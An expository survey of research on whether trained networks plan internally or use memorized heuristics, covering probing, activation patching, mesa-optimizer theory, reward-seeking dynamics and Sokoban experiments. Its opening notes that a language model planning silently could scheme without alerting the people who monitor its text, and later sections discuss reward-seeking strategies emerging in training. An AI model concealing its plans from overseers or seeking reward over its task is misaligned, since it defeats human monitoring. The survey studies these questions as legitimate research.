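# When training produces internal planning and when it produces memorized heuristics

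## What counts as planning inside a network

A neural network plans internally when it chooses an action by working out, within its own computation, where different actions would lead. Training can also produce a network that chooses well by recalling stored answers or applying many narrow rules that happen to work, so strong chess or a well-made rhyme doesn't by itself show that a network plans. The distinction matters on problems unlike those in training, where a narrow rule may fail but planning can still work. It also matters for safety. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a language model that planned without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting the people who monitor its text.

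### One maze, three solvers

Suppose a maze is a five-by-five grid, with the start at the left end of the middle row and the goal at the right end. Two walls, each two squares long, lie directly above and below the third and fourth squares of that row, so the direct route runs through a short corridor. Moving right four times solves the maze, and three quite different programs will produce those moves.

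One program stores a table of mazes and their answers, and the entry for this maze is "right, right, right, right". This is memorization, which means storing answers to particular training instances, so the program fails on new ones.

Another program has no table and follows a local rule of always stepping onto the free neighbouring square closest to the goal, with distance counted in rows and columns. This rule is a heuristic, meaning that it maps recognizable features of a situation to an action without working out the consequences. Researchers speak of a "bag of heuristics" when the combined outputs of many narrow rules produce competent behaviour.

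The remaining program searches for a route before it moves. It lists every square within one step of the start, then every square within two, and so on until a route reaches the goal. Search means generating and comparing several candidate solutions with a procedure that works across many problem instances.

Swapping the start and the goal separates the table from the other two programs, because the table's entry now sends the agent into the outer wall. Restoring the start and goal and placing one block on the fourth square of the middle row, which closes the far end of the corridor, separates the local rule from search. The rule takes the agent two steps right into a dead end, then one step back because the only free neighbour is behind it, then in again, and this repeats forever. Search finds a way round in eight steps. That route has to move farther from the goal by its second step at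 the latest, and only reaching the goal six steps later justifies the move.

| Maze | Stored answer | Local rule | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 steps | 4 steps | 4 steps |
| Start and goal swapped | fails | 4 steps | 4 steps |
| Corridor blocked | fails | loops for ever | 8 steps |

Success in the blocked maze does not prove search, because adding a second rule, "after a dead end, follow the wall", is enough to reach the goal in ten steps. A third rule, "stay out of corridors with a closed end", can reduce that to eight. Varying the walls makes it harder to keep adding rules for particular mazes, since even this small grid allows 2²³ arrangements of walls, about 8.4 million, around a fixed start and goal. For this reason, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, tested their networks on randomly generated puzzles, where no network can succeed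 just by memorizing which action goes with which picture. Success on random layouts is much weaker evidence against rules than against memorization, because following the wall works in a great many new mazes.

### Networks and how they learn

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The input enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives to produce intermediate results, called activations. The activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A plan for one particular maze therefore has to exist in the activations, while the procedure for making plans, like any rule or stored answer, is stored in the weights.

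Today's language models are transformers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the design for non-experts. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of activations for each one. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each token's position use information from earlier positions. The model then uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. Each run produces one token, so generating longer text means appending that token and running the model again.

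A single run of a transformer has only as many successive steps of calculation as it has layers. A recurrent network can take more steps without more weights, because it carries its activations over from one moment to the next and applies the same layers again. Guez and colleagues built one for puzzles, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which can repeat its layers several times before each move.

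Language models first learn by predicting the next token. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next in a human text more probable. The preceding tokens always come from that text, even where the network would have chosen differently. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, and its actions determine the situation it faces next. Training then makes actions more likely when the rewards that follow them add up to more than expected. Guez and colleagues write this total, the return from time *t*, as G = R(t) + γR(t+1) + γ²R(t+2) + …, where γ is at most 1 and can discount later rewards. A step into a dead end lowers the return even if the damage shows only much later. The training is "model-free" when the agent gets neither an explicit model of its environment nor a built-in planning procedure. Neither kind of training targets planning directly, so planning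 can arise only because it improves predictions or brings in reward.

### Two working definitions

Planning is forming possible future action sequences, evaluating their consequences, and choosing an action based on that evaluation. Reinforcement-learning researchers used to also require that the agent do this with an explicit model of its world. The game-playing program AlphaZero fits this definition because it has the rules of the game and a hand-written search procedure. Its successor, MuZero, also fits, since it learns a model and uses a hand-written search. Under this definition, a model-free agent cannot plan, regardless of what its network computes.

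Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the requirement so that they could test whether a DRC agent plans, and concluded that it does. Under their definition, an agent must form plans (sequences of potential future actions), evaluate them by predicting their consequences, by any method, and be influenced by them when it acts. In the blocked maze, this would mean finding activations that represent a route through the corridor, showing that the block causes another route to replace it, and showing that this change alters the agent's steps. Evaluation is the hardest condition to establish, because a route may disappear from the activations after failing an evaluation or because some rule about closed corridors removed it.

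For language models, Hanna and Ameisen start from a word that the model will produce later. They require an internal representation of that word which does two things:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output the word, more than one position ahead.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation also causes the model to output a context that suits the word.

Their example is a sentence beginning "Someone who handles financial records is". If a representation of *accountant* is already active at this point and pushes the model towards *an* instead of *a*, it meets the backward condition. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", by contrast, a representation of *Austin* may be active as early as *Texas*, and deleting it may stop the model from naming the city. But the model would write *is* anyway, so the representation hasn't influenced the words leading up to *Austin*.

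Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use a similar test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They suppress the representation of the later word and let the model continue writing. They count the behavior as planning only if the next token changes, at least one token on the way to the later word changes, and the later word no longer appears. The alternative is improvisation, where the model picks a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

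Neither definition for language models requires evaluation, so a model that settled on *accountant* at once, with no other candidate word, could satisfy both. A positive result in a language model is therefore closer to what chess researchers call look-ahead than to the full planning that Bush and colleagues define.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. For the maze, a researcher would record activations over thousands of runs, label each square with the direction in which the agent later leaves it, and train the probe to predict these labels from the activations. Probes are usually linear, with one list of numbers *w* for each possible answer. The probe multiplies each number in *w* by the matching activation in *g*, adds the products to get a score *w·g*, and predicts the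 answer with the highest score.

Using a simple probe is a safeguard, because a powerful enough probe could solve the maze by itself. Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), describes the concern that complex probes infer features the network never uses. Another safeguard is to compare the probe with a baseline probe that has no access to the trained activations. If the baseline does as well, the trained activations have contributed nothing. Bush and colleagues trained baseline probes on the raw picture of the puzzle, and Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, trained theirs on an untrained copy of the network as well.

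To learn whether a network uses some piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and watch the output. This is called a causal intervention, and activation patching is one of the most precise kinds. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one activation with the saved one, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift indicates that the activation carries information about the landmark rather than handling English grammar. For the maze, the natural pair is the open corridor and the blocked one. If copying a single activation from the blocked run makes the agent detour around an open corridor,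 that activation carries information about the block or something computed from it.

Copying an activation from a failing run into a working one tests whether the activation it replaces was necessary for the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the working run's activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and an activation can pass one test but fail the other.

Ablation is a blunter method, in which the researcher deletes an activation by setting it to zero or to its average value. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) score the necessity of a component as 1 minus the ratio of performance without it to normal performance, and recommend comparing the damage with that from deleting random components of the same size. The score can still be too high if deletion breaks something unrelated to the question, or too low if a backup component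 takes over, as happens in some language models. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup replaced about 70 per cent of the lost contribution.

Steering adds something to the activations instead of removing it. With a linear probe, this means replacing *g* with *g + w*. The probe's score for that answer rises from *w·g* to *w·g + w·w*, and since *w·w* is always positive, the activations represent that answer more strongly. Bush and colleagues steered their agent onto longer routes in this way. Steering too strongly produces nonsense, and Nainani and colleagues classify such cases as "can't say".

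### Why a readable future is not yet a plan

A probe can predict an agent's future actions even when the agent isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When the current number is 4, a probe can predict that 10 will come three outputs later, because 4 determines 10, but the model only needs to add two each time. Similarly, all four steps that the local rule takes in the open maze are predictable from the start, but the rule never represents more than one of them.

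A network can also contain information it doesn't use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer with 0.739 accuracy, about 37 times chance, on trials where the model had just answered incorrectly.

Hanna and Ameisen ran the comparison on a case that earlier researchers had counted as planning. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing a new animal. They used a probe to predict which of four animals would appear from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For Llama-3 8B, the probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was about 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced the activations at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other animal appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases,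 and the original animal usually remained. The probe's score therefore no longer counts as evidence of a plan at that position, though some of the relevant information may lie at other positions, which the swap left unchanged.

A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the network may represent its plan in a form the probe doesn't test for. Bush and colleagues had little success reading "the action in *n* steps" from their agent, which instead represented its plans square by square on the board.

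### World models, look-ahead and search

A network has a world model if it represents the state of its environment and how that state changes. World models are easy to confuse with planning because planning needs predictions, which a world model can supply. Researchers have found that networks trained on lists of Othello or chess moves keep track of the current position, a result that Jenner and colleagues treat as separate from their own question about future moves. An agent could represent every wall of the blocked maze correctly and still follow the local rule into the dead end instead of planning.

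Look-ahead means internally representing future states or moves and using them to choose the current move. A single line of moves is enough. Jenner and colleagues looked for this kind of look-ahead but did not test whether the network compares several lines. Tracing the one route through the corridor would reveal the block, but reaching the goal requires considering a second route, and search begins at that point. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction for text between a model's planning horizon (how far ahead it plans) and its "branch awareness" (how sensitive it is to alternative continuations).

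Search and heuristics also mix. A maze program that always extends whichever route ends closest to the goal uses the local rule to guide its search, and it escapes the dead end only because it has kept a list of other routes. Training can also compress search into rules. The rule "stay out of corridors with a closed end" is the stored result of a short search done once. The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from games in which an earlier network chose its moves with the help of tree search, so its training favoured matching the search's conclusions, however it computed them.

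Guez and colleagues were reluctant to deny that a network plans if it imitates a planner almost perfectly, so they defined planning by behaviour, as the ability to cope with new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra thinking time. This definition is reasonable for measuring performance, but it is less useful for predicting what happens in a maze much larger than any in training, where a network that searches can still do so but an imitator has only its compressed rules. A single network may also work differently in different situations. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network they studied looks ahead in every position, and they deliberately chose positions that a weaker network gets wrong.

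## Theoretical arguments about when training should favour search

For training to produce search, search must have some advantage over rules that would give much the same outputs. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is an influential attempt to work out when it does. In the paper, a mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself runs an optimization process, and the base optimizer is the training process that produced it. To qualify as a mesa-optimizer, a model must search internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Good results are not enough, since a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. The paper offers theoretical considerations instead of experiments because Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers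 mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

### Dividing the work between training and running

On their account, reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum amount of optimization. They measure it in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies (ways of choosing actions) still under consideration, so ten bits narrow 1,024 policies down to one. Training can supply the bits by selecting finely tuned rules, and the network can supply some itself by selecting among actions while it runs. Training has to tune rules for every problem the network might encounter, whereas a network that searches only has to solve the current one.

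Their toy model turns this into a sum. Let *P* be the optimization power of the training process, roughly proportional to the number of training steps, and let *N* be the number of distinct problem instances. Let *x* be the optimization the network does at run time on each instance, and *f(x)* what it costs training to produce a network capable of that. Training spends the remaining *P − f(x)* on tuning rules and has to spread it over all *N* instances. Each instance therefore receives

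(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the *x* that makes this total as large as possible, with *f(x)* no greater than *P*.

They leave *f* unspecified. Suppose *f* is *x²* and *P* is 10,000. Setting the derivative, 1 − 2x/N, to zero gives *x = N/2*. This holds until *x* reaches 100, when learning to search uses the whole budget.

| Instances (N) | Bits from search | Bits from tuned rules | Total | Total without search |
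|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search improves total performance by a quarter of one per cent with ten instances, and makes it ten times larger with a thousand. Performance per instance still falls as the number of instances grows, but it falls less with search.

The effect of diversity here depends on the amount of training. Quadrupling *P* to 40,000 at 200 instances leaves search at 100 bits but adds 150 bits of tuned rules. Hubinger and colleagues noted that developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it, and they thought this generally favoured networks of highly tuned heuristics. They saw Go, chess and shogi as exceptions because the positions are so varied and branch so quickly. They guessed that an ordinary model-free agent could play chess well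 only by learning something like tree search, at least under reasonable limits on computation.

### How many policies a varied task needs

The result depends above all on the assumption that every instance needs a completely distinct policy, which is why training effort is divided by *N*. The five-by-five maze has about 8.4 million possible arrangements of walls, far more than the number of instances in the last row of the table, but following the wall solves a great many of them. If ten rules covered every arrangement, the right divisor would be ten, and the best amount of search would drop back to 5 bits out of 1,002.5. The best amount of search therefore depends on how many different policies the task requires, and generating millions of random puzzles may not raise that number much.

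Hubinger and colleagues concede that their *N* is somewhat vague. For example, it isn't clear whether *N* is larger for an environment whose broad features stay the same while its details vary at random, or for one with two distinct categories of instance, each fairly uniform. They suggest holding diversity constant at every level but one, which is roughly what an experiment on training data has to do.

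The model also assumes that learning to search uses the same amount of the budget whatever *N* is, because search is a general procedure. That seems right for mazes, where one way of extending routes works on any layout. It is much less obvious for a mixture of mazes, chess and cookery, because search needs predictions of what each action will lead to, and those predictions differ between domains. If the full amount were needed again for every instance, so that *f(x) = N·g(x)*, the total would become P/N − g(x) + x, and the best *x* would be the same at every *N* for which the budget was large enough. Greater diversity would then give no extra reason to search. Real tasks presumably lie between these cases, with one search procedure that the network can reuse and a good deal of domain knowledge that it has to learn separately.

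Hubinger and colleagues' only evidence is an analogy with evolution, which had to optimize across a very wide range of environments. It produced plants with simple fixed policies and some animals with nervous systems that can themselves optimize. They describe the comparison as evocative and don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They call the equation itself a toy model with many questionable simplifications, and it is best read as an argument about the direction of the effect. It can't be used to calculate how many kinds of puzzle would be enough to favour search in any actual network.

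### Program length and running time

A second argument for search is based on simplicity and does not require diversity. Base optimizers tend to select simple policies, partly because networks fit simple functions more readily and partly because a network of limited size can't represent very complicated ones. A search procedure can be a compressed form of the policy it produces, since training only has to encode how to find the answers.

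Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a single long maze. If the correct route has 1,000 junctions with three exits each, writing down every turn takes about 1,585 bits. If a general pathfinding program takes 2,000 bits, the list of turns is shorter, so a preference for short programs favours memorization. At 5,000 junctions, the list takes about 7,925 bits and the program still takes 2,000. A strong enough preference for short programs would then select a solver for all mazes, even though training had contained only one.

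The pathfinder is slower, however, because it may have to explore most of the maze before making its first move, while the list needs one lookup per turn. A penalty on running time should therefore favour doing this work during training, when the base optimizer can compute useful heuristics in advance. Hubinger and colleagues speculatively conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem is ever a mesa-optimizer.

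For real networks, the two pressures are hard to separate. A computer program can repeat a loop a thousand times without getting longer, which is why the pathfinder is short. A transformer has no such loop within a single run. To extend a route by one square per layer, it needs separate weights in each layer, and much of the saving in length disappears. A recurrent network like the DRC applies the same weights repeatedly, so the compression argument fits it considerably better. Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a network that can store intermediate results and return to them has more time to finish a computation, which weakens the implicit penalty on slow procedures.

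Hubinger and colleagues argue that training is less likely to favour search inside the network when programmers have already built search into the system. If a hand-written tree search does the optimizing, the network gains less by doing its own. Chess systems like AlphaZero complicate this argument, because their networks also learn to match the results of the built-in search.

Their list of conditions that favour search also includes the presence of people in the data. Humans plan, so predicting what they will do or write may require some machinery for planning, which a network could reuse for its own choices. This may be the most relevant condition for language models, and it doesn't depend on training with mazes or branching games. But a network might also predict most human choices from surface regularities, much as one can guess a chess player's opening moves without calculating anything.

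### Whether gradient descent can get there

Training may never find a network that searches, even if such a network would perform best. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that each improve performance. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned algorithm "reachable" if a path of approximately steady improvement leads to it. They worry that search is not reachable, because much of the procedure may have to be in place before it brings any benefit. For example, a maze network that lists the squares within three steps gains nothing from the list if it cannot compare the routes through them.

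As a rough illustration, suppose the toy model also requires 2,500 bits of training before search produces its first useful bit, so that *f(x) = 2,500 + x²*. With 100 instances, search previously gave a net gain of 25 bits per instance, which the fixed requirement now exactly cancels. Below 100 instances, the best network does not search. Just above 100, it does about 50 bits of search, with no gradual increase in between. Even this is optimistic about training reaching search, because the formula assumes that training can compare no search directly with 50 bits of search, while gradient descent follows only the local slope.

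Search could also develop gradually. Checking whether the next square is a dead end already avoids some mistakes, and checking two squares ahead avoids more. If each extra step of look-ahead improves the score on some training problems, training could extend the look-ahead one step at a time. A training set with puzzles of graded difficulty would then be more likely to produce search than one with only hard puzzles, though the theory doesn't quantify the difference. Hubinger and colleagues argue that more expressive networks also favour search, because a larger space of possible algorithms is more likely to contain one that searches.

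### Capable learners that may not search

When the paper appeared online, one reader disputed its premise. The reader suggested that "just heuristics" could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks, even if built-in search would improve it further. People and systems trained to learn new tasks both learn reasonably well, the reader argued, though neither searches under a strict definition. The reader expected training to produce broadly capable systems that could handle fairly new domains but did not divide cleanly into an objective and a procedure that optimizes for it. The reader gave the example of humans, who often seem unsure of their goals and change them.

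Another reader answered with a game designed to defeat heuristics. On each turn, the player adds the letter A or B to the end of a string, and a cryptographic hash function scrambles the result into a new string. The player wins if the string's first binary digit is 1 after ten turns. The scrambling leaves no recognizable feature that separates good moves from bad ones, so a player relying on features wins about half the time, while a player who can compute all 1,024 sequences of letters will almost certainly find a winning one. The objector accepted the example but did not consider it a realistic task. The game is also a strange test for a neural network, which would have to compute the hash function inside its layers before it could search.

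A more useful reply described how one participant's child learned logic games. She began each new game with random trial and error, backing up whenever an attempt failed. With practice she recognized solutions earlier and earlier, sometimes at first sight. When the puzzles became harder or changed in kind, she went back to trial and error. If she is typical, search and heuristics are stages of the same skill. Search finds the solutions that practice later turns into rules, and the learner returns to search when those rules fail.

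However, the child was moving pieces on a physical board and learning between attempts, so the case doesn't show that a network with fixed weights would do the same thing in its activations. It does suggest looking for any remaining search on unfamiliar puzzles, since a network that has absorbed most of its search into rules should look like a bag of heuristics on familiar ones.

The objector agreed that simulating possible actions and their consequences would count as search, but also argued that one usually lacks a good enough model of the system to do it.

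### When the shortest policy is a habit

Work in neuroscience challenges the compression argument in a different way. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) trained agents under an explicit pressure for short descriptions, and the compressed part of the agent acquired habits.

Their agent contains two policies. One, written π, chooses the actions. The other, π₀, is a simpler reference policy. Training maximizes

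E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

where E[R] is the expected reward, L(π₀) is the length of a description of the reference policy, and L(π | π₀) is the extra information needed to describe π once π₀ is known. The constant λ sets how much brevity counts against reward. Two recurrent networks of identical design produce the two policies from identical inputs. Only the reference network has noisy connections, with a training penalty that favours more noise. Noisier weights carry less information, so this network has to be simple.

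In one experiment, the agent had to navigate to whichever of two locations a cue indicated, and the cue indicated one location more often than the other. After training, only the network for π represented the current goal. When Moskovitz and colleagues removed that network and let the reference policy act alone, the agent ignored the cue and always went to the more frequent location. The same division appeared in the Stroop task, in which people see the name of one colour printed in another and have to report either the word or the colour. The reference network used only the word, which was the more practised response, and ignored the instruction.

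This seems to contradict Hubinger and colleagues, who expected pressure for short descriptions to favour search. Much of the conflict comes from what each compressed policy has to achieve. In the long maze, the program must give the whole correct route, so a short habit that fails at even one junction is not enough. The reference policy can be wrong, because the other network can override it for a penalty. Under those terms, the behaviour that is right most often takes the least information to store.

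The variety of goals affects how much information the other network must supply. Suppose one goal comes up in 90 per cent of trials and the other in 10 per cent, and the two call for different first moves. If the reference policy ignores the cue and gives the moves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the other network must supply an average of 0.47 bits per trial. With a thousand equally common goals that each call for a different action, it would have to supply almost ten bits per trial. A habit summarizes behaviour well only when the range of behaviour is narrow, so having just two goals, one much more common than the other, is close to ideal for a habit.

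The two arguments also measure length differently. When Hubinger and colleagues call a pathfinder short, they mean the length of something like its source code. Moskovitz and colleagues measure how much information a network's weights carry, which is easy to reduce by ignoring an input. Nobody knows in general whether a search procedure is short when encoded in weights. The second measure is closer to what happens in a neural network, so the habit result is stronger evidence than the simplicity of the task would suggest.

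*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes a related pattern in an agent learning to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. Later it reliably headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese where it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the last phase. Regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, fell in steps, while an estimate of the policy's complexity rose in steps. The simplest policy was again a habit that mostly ignored the goal, and training for higher reward moved the agent away from it.

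In both experiments the more complex policy depends on the goal, but it need not involve planning. The heuristic "step towards the cued location" would explain the agent's success in an open space. The habit results are therefore evidence against the idea that simplicity alone produces search. They don't show whether search is the simplest policy that performs well when the mazes are long and varied and have many dead ends.

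### What general agents must know about their world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) have since partly answered the doubt about whether agents have good enough models. In *General agents contain world models*, they proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment, whether or not anyone trained it to.

The theorem concerns an environment that the agent can observe fully, with a finite number of states, fixed rules, and a way to get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals made of up to *n* successive subgoals, and *n* is the goal depth. Its failure rate δ limits its regret: on every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. Let *p* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate of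 *p* whose error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an outcome with a probability of one half and an agent that fails 10 per cent of the time, the bound on the model's error is about 0.25 at a depth of 10, 0.07 at 101 and 0.02 at 1,001. An agent needs a more accurate model to achieve deeper goals or to fail less often. There is no such guarantee at a depth of one, where an agent can be optimal even if the outcome probabilities can't be recovered from its policy.

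In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a door opens 70 per cent of the time when the agent pushes it. The agent will push it a hundred times, and its first action commits it to either the goal that the door opens at most *k* times or the goal that it opens more than *k* times. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal, so as an experimenter raises *k*, the agent's choice switches near 70. The experimenter can therefore estimate the probability from the switching point, without looking inside the agent.

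This method also explains why the theorem does not establish search. It shows that the policy contains enough information for someone to reconstruct a model, but so would a very large table. If a table listed the best first step for every pair of squares in the blocked maze, a reader could work out where the walls are by comparing entries, even though the table never forms a route or compares two routes. The theorem does not require the agent to store the transition probabilities in readable activations or to use them when it chooses.

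A long goal forces an agent to work through consequences in advance only where an early choice affects what is possible later, as when opening one door locks another. Storing answers becomes less practical as goals get longer. With 25 squares, there are 25⁵ sequences of five destinations, or about 9.8 million. This variety should favour computing answers at run time, by the reasoning of Hubinger and colleagues. But an agent can visit five destinations one at a time, in order, with only 25 policies, one for each square.

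The theorem weakens the objection that realistic agents won't have models good enough to search with, because an agent competent across many long goals must have such a model in some form.

### How a strategy spreads during training

The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues compares networks after training. More recent work uses mathematics from population genetics to study which behaviours become more common during reinforcement learning.

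Suppose one training update multiplies the probability of each possible output by a factor *w*, and let *s* be a score for how strongly that output shows some trait. The average of *w* is 1, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The average of *s* therefore changes by exactly the covariance Cov(*w*, *s*). This is the selection term of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits change across generations. Outputs that earn more reward get a larger *w*, so any trait that correlates with reward will become more common, even if the reward function does not refer to it.

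*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates the effect with a simple policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended on an action's hidden quality, not on the trait, and the experiment varied only how the two were related. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer. Search could spread in the same way if attempts that use it earn more reward on average.

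How fast a behaviour spreads depends on how common it already is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula in which a behaviour's log-weight rises by *c·q·A* per batch of training, where *q* is the share of the model's attempts in which the behaviour appears, *A* is its average advantage over other attempts, and *c* is a constant of the training recipe. With equal advantages, a behaviour found in one attempt in ten initially grows a hundred times faster than one found in one attempt in a thousand, and a behaviour that never appears cannot grow at all. This is another form of the reachability problem, and it suggests that whether reinforcement learning can select search may depend on earlier training, which determines what a model tries at first.

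Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a general framework for such questions. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers verified it on several models and training pipelines.

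The variety of training environments may affect which strategies spread. In a simplified calculation, training makes *T* updates, spread evenly over *N* environments. A local trick has an advantage of 0.3 per update in one environment and none elsewhere, so it accumulates 0.3·T/N. A general strategy has an advantage of only 0.03 per update, but in every environment. If everything the model learns about the general strategy in one environment carries over to the others, the strategy accumulates 0.03·T and overtakes the trick once there are more than ten environments. If only a tenth carries over, it needs more than 91. If nothing carries over, the strategy never catches up, because training divides both gains by *N*. The division by *N* plays the same role as in the model of Hubinger and colleagues, and the degree of transfer replaces their assumption that one search procedure serves every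 instance.

*Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse training makes one such general strategy, seeking reward, more likely to emerge. In its toy model, each attempt uses either reasoning about reward or a "local skill", and training continues until nothing changes. Both can improve with practice and transfer between environments. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage at the start and transfers well, it prevails once the number of environments passes a critical value. The rarer such reasoning is initially, the higher this value is, and the relation is nearly linear on a log-log plot.

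Some of the model's assumptions favour this result. It treats the two kinds of skill as separate, so practising a local skill never helps an attempt that reasons about reward, and it simply adds up transfer between environments. The post describes these assumptions as strong and unrealistic and proposes testing them on small language models with known properties. One commenter objected that the model also leaves out the difficulty of acquiring a skill. If reasoning about reward only works by drawing on local skills, a network might do better by continuing to improve those skills.

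These models don't apply directly to internal planning. They count traits that an attempt either shows or lacks, such as a passage of written reasoning about the grader, but a network doesn't usually switch cleanly between searching in one attempt and following rules in the next. Gradient descent strengthens whatever parts of the network contributed to a rewarded action, which may include both search and heuristics.

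Search is also not the only kind of procedure that generalizes. Another commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic generalizes well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. A third distinguished planning with foresight from treating reward as something to manipulate. An agent can do either without the other. In mazes, following the wall transfers to new layouts about as easily as a pathfinding procedure does and is far easier to learn. More varied training will therefore favour search over wall-following only if it includes enough mazes in which following the wall fails or takes too long.

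## Behavioural tests: extra thinking time and unfamiliar puzzles

An agent can get through most mazes by following the wall, so a test for planning needs a task where simple rules fail more often. Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse.

### A puzzle with permanent mistakes

The board is a grid of walls and floor, with several boxes and the same number of target squares. The player moves up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square in that direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player wins when every box is on a target.

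The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there for good. If the corner isn't a target, the level is lost, even though the player can still move. Other mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose two targets lie one behind the other at the end of a narrow corridor. A player who follows a rule like "push the nearest box to the nearest target" fills the front target first, which blocks the back one. The player should fill the back target first, but the reason only becomes visible many moves later.

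Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. That result applies to boards of unlimited size, and small boards may be much easier. Guez and colleagues used computer-generated levels on a ten-by-ten board with walls around the edge and four boxes. The agent gained 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing a box off a target, gained 10 for finishing the level, and lost 0.01 at every step. Each attempt ended after at most 120 steps. They trained the agent on 900,000 levels and tested it on others.

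### How the DRC computes a move

The DRC's encoder first turns the picture of the board into 32 numbers for each square. It is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small set of weights at every position and combines only nearby inputs. What it learns about a box in one part of the board therefore applies everywhere else.

These numbers go into a stack of recurrent layers called ConvLSTMs, each of which keeps its own memory for every square. To update the memory *c* of a square, a layer combines information from that square and its eight neighbours:

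c(new) = f · c(old) + i · u

Here *u* is the proposed new content, *f* sets how much of the old memory to keep, and *i* sets how much of *u* to add. A third number sets how much of the memory the layer passes on. All three numbers are between 0 and 1.

The last layer's output goes back to the first layer, and the whole stack runs again on the same picture. Each run through the stack is called a tick. DRC(D, N) has D layers and runs N ticks per move, so DRC(3,3) applies nine layers in succession using only three sets of weights. After the last tick, the output layers compute a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. The layers' memories carry over to the next move, so the network can continue any unfinished computation.

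Each layer combines detailed information only from neighbouring squares, so that information travels roughly one square per layer, or nine squares per move. Each layer also receives a summary of the whole board, which travels faster. Nothing in the design lists or compares routes, so if the DRC does either, it learned to do so in training.

### Comparing architectures

Guez and colleagues tested two of their behavioural signs of planning, generalization and efficient learning, by comparing the DRC with six other networks on levels that none of the networks had trained on.

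| Network | Levels solved after 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM, 3 layers and 3 ticks | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | 12% | 56% |

The ResNet is a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between layers and no memory between moves. The flat LSTM has memory, which isn't laid out like the board, and its low score indicates that recurrence alone is not enough.

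Researchers had designed three of these networks to imitate planning algorithms. I2A predicts future positions with a learned model, ATreeC structures its computation as a tree of possible actions, and the value iteration network (VIN) repeatedly updates the values of positions, as a classical planner would. I2A's inventors had reported 90 per cent, and Guez and colleagues attribute their own lower figure to differences in training. Built-in planning did help where it suited the task. On a simple navigation grid, VIN solved 80 per cent of levels after a million steps, compared with 30 per cent for the DRC, but the DRC was slightly ahead by ten million.

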